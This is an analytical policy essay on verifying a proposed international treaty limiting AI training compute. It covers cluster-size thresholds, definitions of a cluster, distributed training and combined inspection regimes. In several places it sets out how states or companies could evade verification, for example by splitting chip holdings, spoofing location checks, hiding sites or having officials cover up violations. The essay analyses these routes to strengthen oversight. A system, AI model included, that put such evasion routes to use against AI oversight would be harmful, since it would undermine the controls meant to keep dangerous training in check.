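Any line based on a fixed number of operations becomes less protective as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would also shrink by a factor of three each year. A line of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 5 after one year, about 2 after two, and less than one after three.

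Under other estimates, the line still falls, but on different dates. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. At that rate, the line would fall to about 6 and then to between 2 and 3. MIRI, however, says that more recent data suggest a trend much faster than threefold.

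Progress also comes in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own. Another discovery of that size would, with hardly any warning, justify lowering the line from 16 to about 2. Inspectors could not bring in all the newly covered chips before someone used the discovery.

The line need not fall immediately, because MIRI set its training limit well below the level at which it expects danger. If the danger began at 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and those methods became three times as efficient each year, it would take a little over four years for the danger level to fall to 10^24. But nobody knows where the danger begins, so the margin could be shorter or longer than this. Some of it may already be gone, because MIRI expected one or two years to pass before any such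 agreement took effect, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken three to nine times as much compute.

The draft's ban on research into better algorithms would help a good deal, even if a fair amount of research continued. If secret and accidental progress continued at 20% a year, the line would take almost four years to fall from 16 to 8, the lower figure that Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision. If the ban failed completely, no choice of line would keep the regime working for long. A reader who responded to MIRI thought 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build superintelligence, and concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing such a limit. That conclusion seems right. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it were possible.

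### Lines in laws and proposals

Governments and researchers have suggested lines that differ by a factor of more than 10,000, mostly because they have different training limits in mind and would apply different rules to clusters above the line.

One critic of MIRI's draft thought a limit of 16 H100s was too strict and suggested about 64. The critic reasoned that the largest existing training runs, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, had not caused a catastrophe. If algorithms became ten times better and a secret run of that kind still had to take fifty years, an owner could safely keep 64 H100s. MIRI replied that most of the disagreement came from its lower training limit of 10^24 FLOP, and that the calculation should use the H100's higher speed with 8-bit numbers. That correction alone lowers the critic's figure to 32. Under MIRI's training limit, 64 H100s would need only six months for a forbidden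 run. The two sides would probably choose similar lines if they agreed on how much training is dangerous.

Two other plans set their lines in operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten list them as 10^17 in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and 10^18 in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Owners of clusters above these lines would need a licence. Both plans also ban clusters above a second line, 100 times higher, and ban training above 10^27 FLOP. The largest permitted cluster would take a little over three years to reach that training limit under *A Narrow Path*, and just under four months under *Keep the Future Human*. Both plans are consistent with the formula despite this difference.

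The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025, set a threshold for clusters as well as one for training. As Harned describes it, companies had to report any single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. This is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. Such a cluster could reach the order's training threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. The cluster threshold makes sense for a reporting duty, where the government only wants to know who could build a frontier model, but it would be of little use as a limit on what owners can do unobserved.

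The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an American export regulation from January 2025, set several lines. It measured chips by "total processing performance", and one H100 has 15,840 units. A buyer in most countries could receive up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The seller had to notify the bureau before any single shipment of 3.2 million units, or about 200 H100s. An approved company could have much larger data centres, up to a ceiling in each country that rose every quarter, from 633 million units (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion (about 320,000) in 2027.

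The exemption fits the formula well for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to reach. But it applied to purchases in one calendar year, so a buyer could accumulate several times that number over several years. The rule also assigned checks in nearly the opposite way to a combined regime. Approved companies had to list the chips at each facility twice a year, let officials in to review their records, and explain how they could show that chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing the chips' replies to nearby secure servers. Small buyers signed a certificate, and nobody checked where their chips went afterwards.

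The government never enforced the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded it in November 2026. The new regulation focuses more on who uses the chips. It requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

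The Commerce Department drafted a rule that moved toward grading inspection by size. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are considerably faster than H100s. Buyers of more chips would have had to disclose their business activities and possibly accept visits by American officials. Once one operator had 200,000 chips in one country, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and commit to investment in the United States. Freifeld reported for Reuters on a document that also required foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips to provide government-to-government assurances. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an official called the discussions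 preliminary.

| Line in H100-equivalents | Where it comes from | What applies above it | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Possible revision of MIRI's draft | Declared site and monitoring | 4 years |
| 16 | MIRI's draft | Declared site and monitoring | 2 years |
| 64 | Critic of MIRI's draft | Declared site and monitoring | 6 months |
| About 100 | *A Narrow Path* | Licence | 4 months |
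| About 1,000 | *Keep the Future Human* | Licence | 12 days |
| About 1,700 a year per buyer | AI Diffusion Rule, small orders (rescinded) | Export licence | 7 days |
| 40,000 rising to 320,000 per company and country | AI Diffusion Rule, approved data centres (rescinded) | No further chips under the approval | 7 hours, falling to 53 minutes |
| About 100,000 | US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Report to the government | 3 hours |

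The last column uses MIRI's assumptions about speed and utilisation. This is a harsh test for rules that were not designed to prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP, but it shows that a treaty adopting MIRI's limit could borrow little from them. Only the first three or four lines would give the verifier months to notice a violation.

### A line at frontier scale

If the line were much higher, at 10,000 H100-equivalents, there would be at most a few hundred to a little over a thousand sites to inspect. Satellites could find most undeclared sites of that size, and nearly all universities and ordinary companies could keep their machines. On-chip checks would cover everything else.

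Most of the verification would then depend on those checks. An owner with just under 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, one of 10^25 in 12 days and one of 10^26 in about four months. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take less than five days. If the line were 100,000 H100s, as in the American order, even a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take only about two months, and practically every model to date could have been trained on a cluster below the line.

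Location checks would be almost useless here, because the owner would have no reason to move the chips. The verifier would need proof of what the chips were computing, or at least that they weren't training, and no chip can yet provide this reliably. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and holdings of 10,000 chips, the verifier would also have to detect the run and stop it within about a day. A week-long licence would expire after the run had finished. With holdings of 16 chips, an annual check would still leave a year to stop the run.

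Reliability matters even more than speed. Suppose a cheat needs 200 chips for a two-month run and can get them only from holdings of ten. The cheat then has to deceive the checks on twenty holdings. Even if each check had only a 50% chance of catching the cheat, the chance that all twenty would fail is about one in a million, assuming the checks are independent. In a holding of 5,000 chips, the cheat has to deceive the verifier only once, so a check that works 99% of the time would let one attempt in a hundred become a completed run. This comparison overstates the security of small holdings, because chips of the same design share the same flaws and a method that works on one holding may work on all twenty. But the cheat would still have to collect or connect the chips, which creates further chances of discovery.

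Setting the line between large and small clusters at frontier scale is reasonable if the training limit is also at frontier scale. If training runs above 10^27 FLOP were banned, 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach the limit, so the checks on smaller holdings could be fairly weak. Combining a line of 10,000 H100s with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would be a mistake until chips can resist tampering by determined states and report their work within hours.

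A line of 16 chips is about right for MIRI's limit and today's hardware, with the serious exception of further training on existing models. Location checks below the line don't justify raising it, because they don't reveal a run at the registered address. But if signed readings from the chips, or unannounced visits, could reliably expose a forbidden run within three months, a line of about 100 would be defensible, since a cluster of that size would need almost four months to complete one. With that higher line, however, a cheat could assemble 1,000 chips from only ten holdings, instead of the 63 or more needed with a line of 16.

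### Lowering the line in stages

A treaty can reach its final threshold in stages. The schedule in MIRI's appendix starts with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day. The notes to Article V give a looser example, in which owners would have ten days to declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another thirty days for those above 10,000.

The looser schedule gives officials more time but makes little sense for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a cluster of 10,000 chips could complete 34 forbidden runs in forty days. It would be better to send inspectors to such sites at once and allow the extra time only for moving chips and installing equipment.

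Scher and colleagues defend staging with a precedent from arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned other nuclear tests but left underground ones for later because they were difficult to detect. This precedent supports starting with large data centres, most of which intelligence agencies already know about. It is less encouraging about the later stages, since underground testing continued for decades.

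During a staged reduction, owners also know which sizes will come under inspection next. Someone with 900 chips could split them into groups of 90 before the line reached 100, and then into groups of 15. The draft forbids governments from breaking up clusters to avoid the rules and from rotating chips between sites. Officials can enforce this only if they know where the chips were before the splitting began.

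A combined regime could handle this better by registering chips in clusters of all sizes at the start, then lowering the size threshold for inspections in stages. Owners of small clusters would report serial numbers and addresses in the first weeks, and chips with suitable security features would begin answering location checks. If an owner later divided a cluster, there would be a record of it. No published proposal contains this sequence, and it would not help with A100s and older chips, which can't sign their replies to location checks. Officials would have to photograph and seal those chips or move them early.

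The line could also rise later. If secure chips replaced today's chips, states might return some clusters to their owners under remote supervision. They would be wise to decide this separately, after inspectors had spent a year or two comparing the chips' reports with what they saw at declared sites. A line that rose automatically when new chips came on the market would reward manufacturers for promising security before anyone had tested it.

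### Who may change the line

Under Article III of MIRI's draft, the line between large and small clusters can change in the same way as the training limits. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can propose a new line or, in an emergency, impose one for thirty days. An emergency change then lapses unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approves it by consensus.

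The Director-General's power to act alone is less useful for the cluster line than for the training limits. A lower training limit takes effect as soon as developers hear of it, whereas a lower cluster line requires owners to move their chips, for which the draft allows at least 120 days at the start of the treaty. A thirty-day emergency reduction from 16 to 8 could lapse before most owners had arranged transport. In a combined regime with expiring licences, which today's chips don't have, the Director-General could instead shorten the licences of holdings between 8 and 16 for those thirty days, without requiring owners to move any chips.

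The veto also favors keeping the line where it is. As algorithms improve, the line will repeatedly need to be lowered, and either power can block each change by withholding consent. A government that was secretly using small clusters would have a strong reason to block it, and could truthfully cite the burden on its universities.

Other rules handle change differently. The EU's AI Act, as Harned notes, instructs the European Commission to amend its training threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Diffusion Rule published its ceilings for approved companies up to three years ahead, and these rose over time to let trusted buyers grow. A treaty could schedule reductions instead, lowering the line from 16 to 8 and then to 4 unless the council agreed that research restrictions were working and suspended the next step. Both powers would have to agree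 to stop a reduction, so either could insist on it. States might refuse to sign a treaty that tightened automatically, particularly if they doubted that anyone could enforce a line of 4.

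## What counts as one cluster

A limit on cluster size can't be applied until someone decides which chips to count together. Two servers in one cabinet clearly belong to the same cluster, and two at opposite ends of a campus might. Two in different countries might also belong to the same cluster if they are training the same model.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adds up the speed of a group of chips and, since April 2026, also their memory. If either total exceeds that of 16 H100s, the chips have to be at a declared site. Chips count as a networked cluster if they meet any one of these criteria:

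1. They are physically in the same place.
2. The links between separate machines have a combined bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
3. They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The wording needs fixing before anyone could sign it. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, but the criteria define only a networked cluster. Taken literally, any 17 H100s in the world form a set, so the owner of a single chip would own part of a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues evidently don't intend this, because Article V lets owners keep small holdings elsewhere as long as nobody gathers them, connects them or rotates them between sites. Deleting "set of AI chips or" would solve the problem.

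### Place, links and joint use

Chips in the same building count together even if no cable joins them, presumably because someone could connect them within days. This is the easiest criterion to check, since an inspector only has to count the chips. But the draft doesn't define how large a place is. One of its examples is three servers of eight H100s each in the same building, which doesn't settle whether two neighbouring buildings are one place or two.

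The bandwidth criterion covers chips in different places that are connected almost as well as if they were in one data centre. MIRI explains that the threshold of 25 Gbit/s is slower than the usual links between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people should never exceed it by accident. Inspectors could read the rated speed from the network equipment, or ask the telephone company what kind of line the chips' owner rents.

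The draft refers to the sum of bandwidth between separate machines, but it doesn't specify whether this means the capacity of the links or the traffic on them, and it doesn't mention the public internet. Thirty offices with ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections have 30 Gbit/s between them, and on one reading they would form a cluster even if nobody had ever linked them. A better rule would count the capacity of each site's own connection. Capacity is also easier to check than traffic, which can change overnight.

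Two sites with a slow connection between them may still be working together. To tell training from inference, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second, at least 2,500 times lower than the figure in the draft. If the treaty used their limit to define a cluster, almost any two offices with broadband would count as one cluster.

The criterion of joint use covers chips at any distance and on any connection, which makes it the broadest of the three and the hardest to prove. Eight H100s in an office are legal on their own, so finding them doesn't prove joint use. MIRI acknowledges that although its draft always prohibited small sites from training together, an owner whose site was discovered could deny having done so. Proof would have to come from other evidence, such as the software and logs on the machines, records of traffic between sites, or signed records of the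 chips' connections, which today's chips can't reliably produce.

"Workloads" also covers more than training. A company might answer customers' questions from servers in five cities, sending each question to the least busy server. The servers don't need to exchange anything with one another, but they arguably perform a workload together.

The American executive order of 2023 defined a cluster much more narrowly, counting only machines in a single data centre with networking above 100 Gbit/s (Federal Register, 2023). A company could therefore escape the definition by dividing its machines between two data centres. A prohibition must not leave such a gap, so the draft is right to make any one criterion sufficient, even though this brings in some harmless cases.

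The order counted machines that were "transitively connected", meaning they could reach each other through other machines. The draft lacks this useful detail. Suppose a laboratory has fast links to two others that have no direct link between them. The order's wording would put all three in one group if they were in the same data centre, while the draft leaves the question open.

### Why memory became a second trigger

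The original draft measured clusters only by speed, in operations per second. Scher and colleagues wrote in their notes that memory also matters for training, but less than speed. MIRI has since added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips that stores the model during computation.

Speed is a good measure of what a cluster can do alone, but not of what a site can contribute to a joint project. Many slow sites can be fast together, but each needs enough memory to hold its share of the model. The amendment matters because research, including *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could spread a large training run over sites that each stay below the threshold.

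Chips differ a good deal in their ratio of memory to speed. The A100s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used have 80 gigabytes each, as much as an H100, but are only about a third as fast. Under the old definition, an owner could keep about fifty of them outside declared sites. The new definition lowers the limit to 16. The lower limit also helps in a combined regime, because A100s can't sign replies to location checks. The amendment puts larger holdings of A100s under inspection, so fewer untrackable chips remain below the limit.

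This disadvantages owners who bought high-memory chips only to run large trained models. If a chip is as fast as an H100 but has twice the memory, a laboratory can now keep only eight of them instead of 16.

Memory is also simple to verify. It follows from the chip's model, which an inspector can read from the label and a recent chip can attest to. Unlike speed, it doesn't depend on the number format. MIRI's explanation supports the claim that the change would narrow the loophole by making a secret network of small sites harder to build and easier to notice, though MIRI describes the change as closing it. The treaty still needs a way to prove that sites are being used together.

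### Five hard cases

The table applies the amended definition to holdings that are difficult to classify, and shows what each kind of evidence would add.

| Holding | Covered by the draft? | Location checks | Ownership records | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University with 20 H100s in two buildings | Depends on the cable between them | Too coarse | Show only the total | Settles it |
| One owner with 12 H100s in each of two cities | Only if they work together | Can show they are apart | Show the common owner | Shows the links, perhaps not past use |
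| Cloud firm with ten H100s at each of 100 sites | Unclear | Can show most sites are apart | Show the total, but not joint use | Helps to check the firm's job records |
| Dealer with 500 boxed H100s | Yes | Boxed chips can't reply | Show what should be there | Settles it |
| Room with 100 gaming PCs | Probably | Probably unavailable | Usually incomplete | Settles it |

If the university's buildings count as separate places, its status depends on the network connection between them, so the computing department could bring the physics department under international inspection by upgrading the campus network. It would be simpler to treat a campus as one place. The university might then want to send four chips to a declared site and keep 16, but the draft forbids splitting a cluster so that it no longer counts as one. Read strictly, the draft would require the university to send all 20. The rule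 should allow a split when the chips that leave go straight into monitoring.

Under the same prohibition, the history of the two holdings of 12 matters. An owner who bought them separately is within the rules, but one who had 24 chips in one building and moved half of them to another city to avoid inspection is not, even though the chips are now in the same places. A verifier could tell these owners apart only with a register that goes back to the start of the treaty. The stakes are fairly low, since the 24 chips would need 16 months for a run of 10^24 FLOP. A verifier with limited staff could reasonably leave such an owner alone until a third or fourth holding appeared.

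The cloud firm is more worrying because its 1,000 chips could finish such a run in about twelve days. It also needs software to manage all its sites from one place. The draft's phrase "networked to perform workloads together" might therefore cover the firm from the start, or only once a customer uses several sites for one job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes detecting a training run spread over one provider's data centres as relatively straightforward, because the provider can see all of them. If a customer uses several providers, nobody can see the whole run. Ansari adds that providers' billing records already contain much of the necessary information, including chip-hours, power and network use, but don't cover chips on their owners' premises.

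*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect jobs split across providers. Compute structuring means splitting up a job to stay below a regulatory threshold, much as money launderers split up payments. Providers would verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, which could match jobs that belong together. Seferis and Fist conclude from an analysis of possible scenarios that this would probably work.

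Their assumptions fit domestic regulation better than a treaty. They expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, but a treaty with a low limit has to cover many small ones. They regard a delay of three years or more as effectively safe, since they expect the rest of the industry to have moved on by then. A treaty would hold the rest of the industry back, so a forbidden model would still be dangerous after three years. They also rely on providers to keep honest records, but under a treaty the provider or its government may be the one cheating.

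An advantage of counting by customer is that it avoids the question of what a cluster is. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a limit, without looking at the customer's data. At the speed MIRI assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours, wherever the chips are.

The dealer's boxed chips meet the criterion of place, although it is odd to call them a networked cluster when no network connects them. The draft adds up the rated capacity of each chip, so chips count even while boxed. This is sensible, because 500 H100s could finish a forbidden run in about 23 days once installed. Inspectors could check the serial numbers and seal the boxes. Selling the chips would then be inconvenient, because the draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, even if the dealer sells them two at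 a time.

Under the notes by Scher and colleagues, a cluster of gaming PCs would have to be monitored if it is above the limit and its owner could configure it for AI. By MIRI's comparison, 100 consumer PCs are as fast as 10 to 33 H100s, so by speed they could be above or below the limit. If each graphics card has 16 gigabytes of memory, the PCs have 1,600 gigabytes in total and are clearly above the limit by memory. But the treaty text refers to "accelerator memory", while MIRI describes the same amendment as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, which data-centre chips use and most gaming cards don't. Whether inspectors have to visit gaming cafés could depend on which term applies.

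### Distributed and decentralised training

Inspectors can settle most disputes about whether chips share a building. It is harder to settle whether distant chips are being used together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two forms of such use that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several distant places. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, mainly because it is difficult to get enough electricity at one site. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips, with no central organisation in charge. Start-ups were working towards this in 2025, but none had yet removed every point of central control.

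Distributed training between large data centres does not undermine a size threshold, because each data centre is above it. If the sites are small, one organisation still runs them, and it has a budget, staff and contracts. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends forensic accounting and chip tracking among its countermeasures, and both are most useful against this kind of organisation.

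A combined regime could also limit the total number of chips that one owner, including subsidiaries, keeps outside declared sites. MIRI's draft has no such limit. If the limit were 16, the owner with chips in two cities and the cloud firm would both come under inspection, and nobody would have to prove joint use. Owners could evade the limit through shell companies, and it would burden owners such as a hospital group with two chips in each of ten hospitals. But ownership is much easier to investigate than traffic between sites.

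Such a limit would do nothing about decentralised training, in which each participant may own very little. Under the joint-use criterion, someone who lent a gaming PC to a large project would own part of a covered cluster, and the PC would have to move to a declared site. No government would enforce that, so it would make more sense to prohibit participation in such projects directly. The draft restricts research into distributed and decentralised methods that would allow dangerous training outside monitored facilities, but this comes late for methods already published. Kryś and colleagues estimate that start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by 2025.

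Volunteers can assemble a lot of computing power. Folding@home, a scientific project that runs on donated computers, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second, nominally equal to about 1,000 H100s. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is very different work, so the figure shows only roughly how much computing power people might contribute.

They also stress that the new methods change how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need. At MIRI's assumed speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP in one year takes at least 32 H100s, whether they are in one room or in 32 homes. Nobody would notice 32 misused chips among hundreds of thousands of dispersed ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 3,200, and hiding that many would be much harder. A treaty with the higher limit could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about what counts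 as one cluster, but one with MIRI's limit could tolerate very little.

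## Whether the combination inherits the strengths or the weaknesses

Inspectors can learn a great deal about a declared site, while remote checks establish little about ten chips in a laboratory. A regime that uses both might be as reliable as the inspections or as unreliable as the remote checks. The argument for pessimism has three premises:

1. Each chip faces only one of the two checks, depending on the size of the holding it belongs to.
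2. A violator can choose which check to face and will choose the easier one.
3. A violation on dispersed chips is as dangerous as one at a large site.

If all three hold, the regime is only as good as its weaker half. States could double their spending on inspections without making a careful cheat any more likely to get caught.

### One check or two

The chance of detection depends heavily on whether a violation has to get past one check or both. Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier has a 90% chance of catching a hidden large site and a 30% chance of catching misuse of dispersed chips. A cheat who can choose freely will use dispersed chips and needs to get past only that check, so the chance of detection is 30%. Raising the chance of catching a large site to 99% would make no difference.

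Now suppose that the violation has to get past both checks and that they fail independently, so that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. The cheat escapes only if both fail, and the chance of detection is:

1 − (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.93

A combined regime contains both situations. With the same invented numbers:

| Way of cheating | What could catch it | Chance of detection |
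|---|---|---|
| Use dispersed chips at their registered addresses | Checks on dispersed chips | 30% |
| Build a hidden large site from chips that nobody registered | Search for hidden sites | 90% |
| Build a hidden large site from registered dispersed chips | Both | 93% |

The premise that each chip faces only one check is false for a cheat who has to collect registered chips. The cheat must hide the building the chips move to, and the chips must either stop responding or appear to respond from their old addresses. The premise is true for small holdings of chips that train together over the internet without moving, because location checks would show all of those chips where they should be.

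Even for collected chips, 93% is optimistic. If all the chips come from one city, location checks are unlikely to detect the move, and the verifier must rely mainly on the search for the site. A site with 200 chips is also much harder to find than one with 10,000. If the search had a 20% chance of finding it, and the remote checks still had a 30% chance of detecting the missing chips, together they would detect the violation 44% of the time.

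### How freely a cheat can choose

Baker and colleagues make a version of the weak-link argument themselves, but they qualify it in two ways. The first is that a cheat may choose a riskier method because the safer one is expensive and inconvenient. A company with 100,000 chips at a declared site already has the electricity, engineers and fast links there. To use dispersed chips instead, it would have to buy them in small lots through other companies, rent rooms for them and put up with slow connections. It might prefer to cheat at the declared site and risk being caught by the inspectors.

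A government could afford the dispersed method more easily. The assumption that a violator can choose freely is therefore most accurate for rich states willing to spend heavily on evasion, and those are the violators of most concern under a treaty between the United States and China.

The other qualification makes the regime look worse, because a cheat can commit small violations in several places that add up to a large one. Half of a run of 10^24 FLOP might take place during supposedly idle hours at a declared site and the other half on dispersed chips, with neither half exceeding the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation the treaty is meant to prevent. Under MIRI's limit, each part of a combined regime would then have to detect unauthorised training of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in a year.

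### Chips that belong to neither half

The weakest part of the regime may be finding undeclared chips, rather than either half of the combination. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored facilities, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They conclude that the third task becomes unworkable first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Officials can always cut the electricity to a monitored building, and states could halt production of advanced chips if tracking failed, because so few factories make them. Neither fallback works for a building that nobody knows about. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones.

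Routine inspections and location checks don't cover unregistered chips. If a search has a 10% chance of finding a hidden site with 200 chips, a cheat who can fill the site with unregistered chips has a 10% chance of being caught, and better remote checks on registered chips would not raise it. Money for those checks might do more against this cheat if it paid for investigators who trace old sales.

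### When training below the line is dangerous

The third premise, that a violation on dispersed chips is as dangerous as any other, depends on the training limit. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a year-long forbidden run would take 3,200 H100s, which would cost about $100 million at 2025 prices and fill 200 holdings of 16. With MIRI's limit of 10^24, it would take 32 chips, which would cost about $1 million and fit into two holdings. A 30% chance of detection could be adequate under the higher limit, because few people could attempt the violation and checks could detect it at any of many holdings. The same chance would be a serious weakness under MIRI's limit.

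The scale of the damage matters too. In the invented example, a hidden large site escapes detection one time in ten, and misuse of dispersed chips goes undetected seven times in ten. If cheats attempted both equally often, the large site would still be the greater risk whenever it could do more than seven times as much damage. States would then be right to spend more on inspecting large sites, even though inspections already work better than chip tracking.

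Someone who thinks that any run above the limit might cause human extinction will not accept this reasoning. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, so they can accept that a run slightly above it would probably be harmless. But further training of existing models starts from systems that are already capable, and a single holding of 16 chips could take it past the limit in 73 days. Inspecting large sites does not help against this kind of violation, so the weaker half of the combination, tracking dispersed chips, matters a great deal.

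### Failures that both halves share

The 93% figure also assumes that the two checks fail independently, which they won't if one government controls both. Suppose the same government decides which buildings inspectors may enter and keeps the records of who holds dispersed chips. To hide a site built from registered chips, it has to steer inspectors away from one building and alter some entries in its own database, and the same few officials can do both.

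If there were a 20% chance that officials would arrange such a cover-up, and it always worked, the chance of detection would fall from 93% to about 74%. A 3% chance would cancel the gain from adding the second check. If the government were certain to arrange one, the two checks together would detect nothing.

A combined regime could easily create other shared failures. Both halves would use the same register, so neither would have a record of a chip missing from it. If the verifier put the servers for location checks inside declared sites, a government that interfered with those sites could also distort the location checks. If the chips at declared sites had the same security design as the dispersed ones, a single flaw would affect both, although inspectors at the declared sites would still have their own meters and direct observations.

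MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, contains part of a remedy. The technical body would pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, and each country would run its own verification effort. In a combined regime, each could also operate its own servers for location checks and hold a complete copy of the chip register, so that neither could quietly change an entry later.

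Copies don't help if the information was false when officials first entered it. To catch false entries, the verifier needs records from outside the country it is checking. Nvidia's sales records are a fairly independent check on China but a much weaker one on the United States, whose government has power over the company. The reverse is true of Huawei's. The verifier would learn the most by comparing these records with those of the factories and memory makers in other countries, which also know roughly how many chips they supplied parts for.

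### Six layers of verification

The best developed case for redundancy comes from Baker and colleagues, who drew on published research and interviews with 18 experts. Each of their six layers is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip signs a record of the work it has done | Owners may be able to break current designs |
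| Taps on the network | A device samples data passing between chips and compares them with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Analogue sensors | Power and heat reveal more computation than the owner declared | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations deliberately | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Staff give violations away by contradicting each other | People may lie successfully |
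| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted messages | Others can't easily confirm what an agency reports |

The layers that depend on people also make the technical ones harder to defeat. To defeat a chip's security features, a state might need people to find a flaw, open the hardware or change a design at the factory, and any of them could report it to a foreign official. This answers the pessimistic argument well, because a cheating state can't avoid all six layers by choosing one kind of site.

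The answer is much less convincing for small holdings, because the scheme is designed for thousands of chips. For small-scale use of an existing frontier model, Baker and colleagues think only the security features on chips and the network taps might work. They expect sensors to be too imprecise, and whistleblowers and interviews to be unreliable because so few people would be involved. Both reasons also apply to a small training run. A combined regime therefore has only two of the six layers where it is weakest, and one of them, the network taps, requires someone to install a device in the laboratory and make sure it stays there.

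Many of the technologies also do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a serious opponent. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for checking that hardware is genuine. One hardware-security expert said that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of. Replacing four million H100s because of a flaw that no update could fix would cost about $120 billion.

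The layers that depend on people could be ready much sooner, but they may weaken with time. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, which suggests roughly how many people might know about a secret project of that size. As AI systems take over more of the programming, a violator will need fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though people could remove this behaviour.

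They also worry that verification could be abused, and that it can leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They do not recommend developing better lie detectors, although these would make interviews more reliable, because governments could misuse them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve each use of tools that can disable chips as well as check them.

### Checks that reach both halves

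Sales records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections can expose violations at large sites, in small holdings and in places that fall into neither category. These shared checks help the weaker half of the system most. Suppose that together they had a 50% chance of exposing any given violation, independently of the other checks. In the invented example, the chance of catching misuse of dispersed chips would rise from 30% to 65%, while the chance of catching a hidden large site would rise only from 90% to 95%.

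#### Sales records

Scher and colleagues would collect several years of records from chip designers, distributors and the companies that build servers. Domestic authorities would see all the records, while foreign inspectors might check only samples. They argue that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through channels that left a trace.

A combined regime could make better use of these records than MIRI's draft, because it would also register small holdings. Officials could then check this sum:

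chips sold = chips at declared sites + chips in small holdings + chips destroyed + chips missing

Under MIRI's draft, nobody counts the small holdings, so investigators can't tell how much of the shortfall is legal, and the shortfall could be large. Epoch AI could not trace roughly 4.5 million advanced chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies. A register of small holdings would remove honest owners' chips from these totals and leave investigators with fewer to look for.

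The total has to include every chip, so an error in either the site inspections or the tracking of dispersed chips affects the combined result. A false entry for a small holding could account for a chip that is really in a hidden site. Officials would need to visit a sample of holdings before they could trust the total.

#### Whistleblowers

The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would protect employees, suppliers and officials who report violations, as well as their families. It would void confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports and have states offer informants asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear safeguards contain no such protection against an informant's own government. The draft does not include payments to informants. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggests following a US program for financial fraud, which gives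 informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. A bill that would do the same for illegal chip exports has passed the US Senate.

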